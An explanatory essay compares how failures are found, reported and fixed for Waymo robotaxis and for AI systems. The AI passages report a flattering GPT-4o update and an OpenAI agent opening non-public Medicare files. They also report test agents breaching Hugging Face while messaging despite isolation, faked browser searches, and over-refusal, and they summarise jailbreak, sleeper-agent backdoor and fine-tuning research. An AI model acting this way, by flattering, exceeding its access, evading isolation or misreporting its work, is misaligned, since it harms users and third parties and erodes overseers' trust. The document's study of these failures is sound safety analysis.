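1. A failure happens.
2. Someone notices it and realises that something is wrong.
3. The news reaches the developer.
4. The developer records it with a measure of exposure, such as the miles driven or messages answered in the same period.
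5. Regulators, users and other developers learn of it.

A failure can go unreported or be lost at any step before the developer records it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five affected people notices the failure, one in ten of those complains, and half of the complaints reach someone who understands them. The developer then records one failure in 100, and anyone who counts only recorded failures will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 100.

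Failure counts are hard to interpret without data on exposure. If complaints double in a month when use also doubles, the failure rate may not have changed.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an unoccupied Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

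The software had therefore detected the hazard but had not treated it as a reason to stop. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, numbered 26E026, doesn't give a cause. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that Waymo overcorrected because some of its cars had earlier stopped dead in traffic at small puddles. That is a journalist's guess, but it fits Waymo's description of the defect.

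Waymo restricted its service on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. Its Safety Board reviewed the incident on 24 April and decided on a recall. US rules give a manufacturer five working days to report a defect after identifying it, which made the deadline 1 May. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), gives that day as the report date, although the public copy of the report has a submission date of 6 May. News of the recall came out on 12 May, 22 days after the incident.

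The record of exposure was much weaker. The report covers 3,791 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) describes this as the first precise public count of Waymo's US fleet; the company had previously said only that it had more than 2,000 vehicles. But the number of cars doesn't show how often they encountered deep water, or how often they drove into it. Without those two numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the car in San Antonio did something rare or something that Waymo's cars did at most floods.

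Texas Public Radio reports that another Waymo was stranded in floodwater in San Antonio earlier in April, and SFist mentions videos of Waymo cars stalled on flooded streets in Austin. Waymo's chronology in the recall report begins with 20 April. The earlier cases may have happened on slower roads, which Waymo's definition of the defect doesn't include, but they were still evidence that its cars would drive into floods.

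A month after the San Antonio incident, a flood in Atlanta revealed a weakness in the interim limits too. On 20 May a Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road there, and Waymo said the water had risen faster than the National Weather Service issued its alerts (EVWire). Limits that depend on forecasts can't keep a car out of a flood that arrives before the warning. The next day Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, with San Antonio already paused (TTNews, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Service in San Antonio resumed in September, after Waymo had improved its software's detection of floodwater (CultureMap, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026). In November Waymo also paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in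 San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

### What US crash rules require, and what they miss

Operators of automated cars in the United States must report crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A crash counts even if the automated car hit nothing, provided its driving contributed to the impact. The order applies if the automated system was switched on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash.

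| Deadline | Crashes that an operator of automated cars must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | A death, a person taken to hospital, an air bag that opened, a vehicle that needed towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage, or with less if the automated car was the only vehicle or hit something |

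An operator's duty to report a crash begins with an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified it. Late or incomplete reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, so it is risky to ignore a crash that others have seen.

Without an impact, there is usually no crash to report. A car that stalls in standing water has not hit a road user or, on an ordinary reading, any property. It may need towing, but towing counts only after a crash. The car that ended up in Salado Creek is a harder case, because it may have hit something on the way. Waymo still had to report the flood problem to NHTSA, because manufacturers must report safety defects whether or not anyone has crashed. But that duty begins only when the company decides there is a defect.

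Crash reports would also miss the incidents behind Waymo's November recall, in which cars entered closed freeway lanes without causing a collision. Public school systems, not crash reports, documented 25 illegal passes of school buses in Austin and Atlanta (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews, including cars that blocked ambulances or drove into active emergency scenes. A rule that counts only impacts would score a car as successful if it stopped to avoid a crash and blocked an ambulance.

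In the spring of 2026, NHTSA considered widening its reporting order. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) responds to public comments that asked the agency to add near misses, fleet mileage and independent checks of the reports, among other things. NHTSA declined all three. It said that near misses would add to companies' workload and that it can request mileage when it investigates. It already expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated cars, each taking two hours. It calls the order an early-warning mechanism that isn't meant for like-for-like comparisons between companies. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which may reopen these questions.

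The agency's position is reasonable if the aim is to decide which crashes to investigate. But nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. Companies also no longer have to file a report for a month with no crashes, so a company that drove a million miles without a crash looks the same in the reports as one that did not drive.

Near misses would be useful because they come earlier and in larger numbers than crashes, but it is difficult to agree on what counts as one. An impact is fairly easy to establish, whereas two companies could set different thresholds for how close is too close, and the one with the stricter threshold would look more dangerous.

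NHTSA publishes the crash reports, with monthly updates. Companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written description. The exception for the written description is important, as the Austin crash report with the police officers showed.

### Three AI failures and how they surfaced

The failure on the flooded road was fairly easy to find, because the company that built the software also owned the car and knew within hours. Three failures of OpenAI's systems were found in different ways.

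| Failure | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | Who made it known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | From 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | Users, within days |
| Files on an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | OpenAI, on 10 September |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July |

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported in May that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began the release on a Thursday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. On Monday it started to restore the old version, which took about a day.

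OpenAI's usual sources of feedback had been misleading. The update did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured flattery. One of the changes had also made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that flatter them, so a developer who relies on ratings to find this failure will see favorable results instead.

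Users found the failure quickly because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and the change was large enough to produce absurd answers, which they posted publicly. A smaller shift in the same direction might have lasted for months, since no single answer would have looked strange.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, one to three months later, and reported it on 10 September, 10 to 14 weeks after the event.

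An opened file looks the same as it did before, so this kind of failure is harder to notice than a car in a creek. Someone has to examine a record of what the agent did, or of who visited the portal, and recognise that the access was improper. The report also came at least ten days after OpenAI learned of the incident. A company needs some time to establish what happened, but meanwhile the owner of the files may not know there is anything to investigate.

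An intrusion at Hugging Face began on 11 July 2026 during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could complete the second step alone. Hugging Face could see an intrusion but not necessarily whose agents were behind it, while OpenAI had its agents' records but had not recognised the attack in them. A victim with a smaller security team might not have noticed the intrusion, and discovery would then have depended entirely on OpenAI. Anthropic found its misconfigured tests by reviewing its own past tests.

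On 26 August OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the intrusion. According to METR, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Few AI incidents have a published measure of exposure like this. That more than half of the agents joined suggests they would probably do it again in the same conditions, whereas one in 1,200 would have suggested an unusual accident.

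### Why AI developers find out less

A robotaxi records what its sensors detect and what it does, so after a crash an engineer can usually work out what happened. NHTSA notes that automated cars tend to have relatively advanced recording, which is why operators can describe their crashes in detail.

A chatbot provider has records too, but many of them are private conversations that its staff shouldn't browse. Some business customers pay for the provider to keep no copy of their conversations. Even a complete log doesn't show what happened afterwards. If a person follows bad advice about a medicine and ends up in hospital, the log contains the advice but not the hospital visit, unless the person comes back to complain.

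Harm from a crash is also physical and happens at a specific time and place. AI can cause that kind of harm too, but many of the harms people worry about are spread thinly over many users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Most of them may have been unwell before they used ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. Investigators can't tell from a single transcript whether the chatbot made someone worse. They would need to compare users with similar people who didn't use it, whereas a crash investigator can often establish the cause from one case.

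Control over the product affects the third step and what follows it. Waymo owns all the cars in its recall, so it had no owners to notify, and it applied the interim limits to the whole fleet on the day of the flood. OpenAI had a similar advantage with GPT-4o because ChatGPT runs on machines it controls. It has less of this advantage when another business builds a product on its model. That business hears the users' complaints, but it may not know whether the fault lies in the model or in its own software. OpenAI sees the requests without knowing what they are for.

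When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download and run it, and the developer may see nothing of how it is used. The developer has no logs or message counts from these copies, cannot withdraw them, and learns of a failure only if someone outside reports it. But open weights also let outside researchers examine the model closely, and they may find faults that the developer missed.

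Exposure is also harder to establish for AI. NHTSA's reports omit robotaxi mileage, but Waymo publishes its own mileage, so people can combine the two. AI companies occasionally publish user numbers but seldom report how many messages concerned medicine or how many tasks gave an agent access to someone's files. Those figures are needed to turn a list of incidents into a rate.

Public incident databases don't fill this gap. The OECD's AI incident monitor collects news articles and labels them with software. Its entry *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* concerns the June recall over freeway construction zones. The harm is labelled as physical injury, but the AI-generated explanation is only that harm "has occurred or was imminent". Such a database helps people find out about known incidents, but it contains only what journalists have noticed, and the number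 of entries rises and falls with press interest.

### Studying use without reading conversations

Developers can reduce the conflict between privacy and discovery by having software read the conversations and showing staff only summaries of large groups. Anthropic described such a tool, Clio, in December 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details.
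2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
3. A language model writes a title and a short description for each group.
4. Software discards groups with too few people or conversations in them, and a final check removes descriptions that could identify someone.
5. Analysts browse the groups that remain.

Clio identified topics with 94% accuracy in a test on invented conversations whose topics were known in advance. It has also found a network of accounts producing spam designed to rank highly in search engines, although each request looked harmless on its own. Clio also showed that Anthropic's other safety filters had sometimes wrongly flagged job seekers working on their own CVs.

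This helps with the second step, because analysts don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. But the tool discards small groups to protect privacy, which also hides rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that it discards any group of fewer than 100 people, and a new failure affects one user in ten million. The failure would affect about 80 people on a service with 800 million users, so it would never reach an analyst, even if the software read every conversation. Heavy-tailed failures are the most likely to be missed this way.

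A topic summary also shows what people asked about more readily than whether the answers were right. A group called "advice on medicines" would look normal even if a tenth of the advice were dangerous. To catch this, somebody has to add a question about quality, such as whether the model claimed to have done something it hadn't, and by then the developer already suspects the failure. Clio is probably more useful for finding new uses than for finding new faults in familiar ones.

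### What AI developers must report

Laws in the EU, California and New York require, or will soon require, developers of the most capable models to report some incidents.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the first report of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also asks developers to look for incidents in places such as news reports and social media, and to make it easy for users and businesses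 that build on their models to report them. These two measures are the most direct attempt in any of these laws to improve the second and third steps.

California's law took effect in January 2026. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

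- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

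New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours.

These definitions would have missed much of what happened in the three cases. A flattering chatbot fits none of California's four kinds. Files opened on a health portal would fit only if someone came to harm or the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that pointed to catastrophic risk. One could argue that the intrusion at Hugging Face fits the fourth kind, because the agents exchanged messages when they were supposed to be isolated. Under the EU code, the intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report it. But the EU's duties concern models on its market, and this was an internal test, so a lawyer could also dispute whether those duties applied.

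In all three places, the deadline starts when the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that a reportable incident has happened. US crash reports work the same way, but it makes little difference there because operators usually learn of a crash quickly and an unverified allegation is enough to start the deadline. For the Medicare portal, no deadline could have started before August. A developer that examines its agents' records every day has more to report, and sooner, than one that seldom looks, so the rules may give developers a reason not to look unless regulators also check how they search.

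The rules for making reports public also differ. NHTSA's crash reports go online every month, so researchers can read individual cases and look for patterns the agency missed. California exempts its AI incident reports from public records requests, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. A summary protects trade secrets and details that attackers could use, but another developer may need those details to check whether its own model fails in the same way.

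## Whether a fix for one failure holds

Finding failures in the field makes a product safer only if the developer can then fix them. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good test of whether a developer can do this, because cameras on the buses recorded its cars before and after the fix.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta with no safety operator on board came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. It stopped at first, then steered round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm. A media report led NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to open an inquiry on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA knew of only one incident, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so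 it thought there had very likely been others.

The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The cameras recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

Waymo's engineers identified a cause in October. According to Waymo, the feature that stops its cars holding up priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before. But a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo told NHTSA that it decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of its normal release schedule. The correction reached all 3,067 affected vehicles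 between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo had told the school district on 5 November that the updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since that message, and demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused. The five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because they apparently happened by 14 November, when some cars may still have had the old software.

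On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had a fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company said it believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers. The recall changed nothing in the cars because Waymo had finished installing the correction on 17 November. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, but Waymo's filing describes only one fix.

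The district also tried to help in early December by lending Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. "After that, they had another two or three violations," the district's head of transportation, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The most recent violations listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) were on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. The NTSB mentions another report from 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

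On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. A query can lead to a wider recall, but it isn't a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

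### What the incident counts show

Most incidents came after the fix, so it didn't remove the problem, but it could still have helped a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars illegally passed 30 buses in the three months before the fix and 36 in the 12 months after it. Most incidents would then have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%.

Waymo's January claim of "material improvement" may have been true, but Austin's early figures are too small to establish it. The cameras recorded 19 violations in about 12 weeks, roughly 1.5 a week. They recorded the next five over the two months to mid-January, which included perhaps five and a half weeks of school. At the old rate, they would have recorded about eight in that time, and chance alone would produce five or fewer a little under one time in five.

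The absence of citations since March is better evidence, with two reservations. The period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Also, a car usually gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it, so a city whose buses have no cameras will produce few citations however the cars behave. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week (Education Week, 2026), though that may include moving buses. If the cars met 2,000 stopped buses a week over 20 school weeks, and every illegal pass led to a citation, having no citations would imply an upper limit of about one illegal pass in 13,000 encounters. If only one bus in ten had a camera, the limit would be about one in 1,300.

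Waymo also says that its cars do better than people. Koopman disagrees, because about 200 Waymo cars in Austin committed 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, and he puts the figure for human drivers at around one per 100. But NHTSA's figures imply that each Waymo drives about 1,000 miles a week, roughly four times the American average. Adjusting for mileage would reduce the gap from twelvefold to about threefold. Waymo's cars still look worse by this estimate, though it doesn't account for how often each group encounters a stopped bus.

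Austin police point out that about 98% of drivers who got a citation in the first semester didn't get a second one. Koopman takes this as a sign that people learn faster than the robotaxis. The evidence is weak, because if only about one car in 100 gets a citation in a semester, nearly all the cited drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing.

### Why the fix may not have held

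Nobody outside Waymo has established why the violations continued, and there are at least four candidate causes.

Waymo may have fixed only part of the problem. Its recall report describes cars that stop or slow for a bus and then move too early. Koopman says this doesn't match the videos, many of which show cars that don't visibly stop or slow, and Hafezizadeh says some cars didn't stop first. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, but the Austin cameras alone had recorded 19 violations by mid-November. The remaining seven may have had another cause, though some of the gap could come from counting citations instead of recordings.

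The way the cars learn to drive may also make a fault hard to remove. In conventional software an engineer can find and change the rule that caused a mistake, but a driving policy learned from examples has no single rule to edit, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusted together. Koopman suspects that Waymo has moved to end-to-end learning, in which one trained system handles most of the steps from sensor data to driving decisions. He thinks this makes unwanted behaviour hard to train away, though his later essay still calls the explanation speculation. Waymo's account is slight evidence against this explanation, since it describes a prediction method and a separate feature for not blocking priority vehicles. Engineers could add a fixed rule that the car must not move while a stop arm is out, but the car would still have to recognise the arm.

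A third possibility is that the fix worked on the examples used to build it but didn't generalise. Waymo said the parking-lot session collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". Seven buses in a parking lot can show many light patterns, but little of the traffic, glare and side streets of a real school run. Poor generalisation is plausible for any learned system, but there's no public evidence that it explains the violations in Austin.

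The evidence is strongest for human error, but only in one incident. Better driving software wouldn't have prevented the 12 January failure, because the car had stopped correctly and drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals.

Waymo says that it validated the fix before releasing it. Koopman argues that the later violations therefore cast doubt on Waymo's validation in general, including its checks on other fixes. This is a fair worry, though some of the later violations may have had causes that the fix was never meant to address. Koopman thinks Waymo should treat stopped school buses as outside the cars' operational design domain until it can prove that the problem is solved. School districts publish the places and times of their stops, so Waymo could avoid many of them without relying on its cars to recognise a bus.

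### Retraining a language model

Because of how language models work, they have no rule that a developer can edit to correct a failure. A developer who wants a model to stop giving a certain kind of answer usually trains it on examples of better answers, but can't be sure the change will extend to cases the examples didn't include.

A fix for one failure often doesn't cover variations of it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, such as how people used to make a particular weapon. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the original requests, but with up to 20 rewordings of each, it complied at least once for 88% of them. Training an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to refuse past-tense requests largely stopped the attack, so the fix worked once the researchers knew which variation to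 include. They also had to mix in enough ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing harmless questions.

Retraining can also hide a failure. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They then searched for other prompts that caused the same misbehaviour and trained the models not to misbehave on them. The models stopped misbehaving on these prompts but continued when the trigger appeared. A developer who knew only about the prompts found by the search would have concluded that the fix had worked. The researchers planted this flaw on purpose, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, not that it's common.

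In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems working as automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. The fixes were tested on cases that hadn't been used to develop them. Unseen cases matter even more when software does the research, because it can try many fixes and a useless one may eventually pass by luck, just as a car may eventually pass a test drive that its developer keeps repeating. The final test therefore has to use cases that had no influence on which fix the system chose.

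### Filters, prompts and going back a version

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one example of each of several kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write many variations, and trained a filter on the result. Their best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. For attacks that differed more from the examples, the factor was more than 15. That is still a large improvement from one example of each kind, but a developer who tested only close variations would greatly overestimate how well the filter blocks less similar attacks.

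A filter can stay in place when the developer replaces the model behind it, so the fix doesn't have to be repeated for each version. Filters usually block some harmless requests too. Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, and refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points. That increase would still mean 38,000 extra refusals in ten million conversations.

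The quickest fix is to change the system prompt. OpenAI started with this for its flattering GPT-4o update, and said it reduced much of the harm. But a business that builds a product on a model usually writes its own system prompt, so a change to ChatGPT's prompt doesn't reach that business's users. The model may also follow the instruction less reliably in a long conversation.

OpenAI's full solution was to restore the previous version. This is the most dependable fix for a fault introduced by an update, because the developer already knows how the old version behaves in use, but it also undoes the update's improvements. Waymo had traced its school bus fault to one release, so it may have faced a similar choice, but it sent out a correction instead. Restoring an old version doesn't help when every version has had the fault, which is the case for most jailbreaks.

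Repairs don't always survive later training either. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. A developer who trains a model further for an unrelated purpose can therefore undo an earlier repair by accident.

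Known failures can reappear in later models. OpenAI found calculator hacking, the faked browser searches, in GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 still did it. OpenAI may not have seriously tried to fix it by then, so this doesn't show that a repair failed, but identifying the failure wasn't enough to keep it out of later releases.

### What a convincing check of a fix needs

To test the fix on unseen variants, the developer should set some cases aside before starting the repair and have someone else write more. For school buses, these would include side streets, low sun, buses from makers that weren't in the training data, and cars ahead that illegally pass the bus. For a language model, they would include translations, changes of tense, and requests spread over several messages. The past-tense result suggests that a simple variation nobody thought of can matter more than hundreds of close copies of the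 original.

A few successful repeats of the original case are weak evidence that a fix worked. If the failure used to occur once in 1,000 tries, then by the 3/n limit a developer needs about 3,000 tries without a failure to conclude that the rate has fallen at all, and about 30,000 to conclude that it has fallen tenfold. The developer also has to test under the same conditions before and after the fix, or correct for the difference.

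To tell whether a fix holds after release, a developer needs the number of encounters as well as the number of failures. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked about every relevant software change, including any planned for the next 120 days. With those answers, the agency could calculate a rate of illegal passes for each version. Outsiders can't do so without the number of encounters and the total number of incidents.

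A fix is most likely to cause a new fault by overcorrecting. A Waymo trained hard to wait for school buses might also wait behind one that has parked for the afternoon, and a model trained to refuse one dangerous request may refuse harmless ones that resemble it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. Developers can run prompts like these before and after each repair, along with the tests for every failure they have already fixed.

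A fix can also cause faults unlike the original problem, which are harder to test for because the developer doesn't know where to look. The school bus fault came from a change to how Waymo's cars predicted other road users, which made an old feature misfire. The best protection is probably to release a fix to part of the fleet, or to a small share of users, and compare all tracked failures there with those under the old version. Waymo sent out its correction in stages over 12 days. But if the correction had done nothing, the cameras would have recorded only two or three violations in that time at Austin's rate of about 1.5 a week, even if every affected car had received it on the first day.
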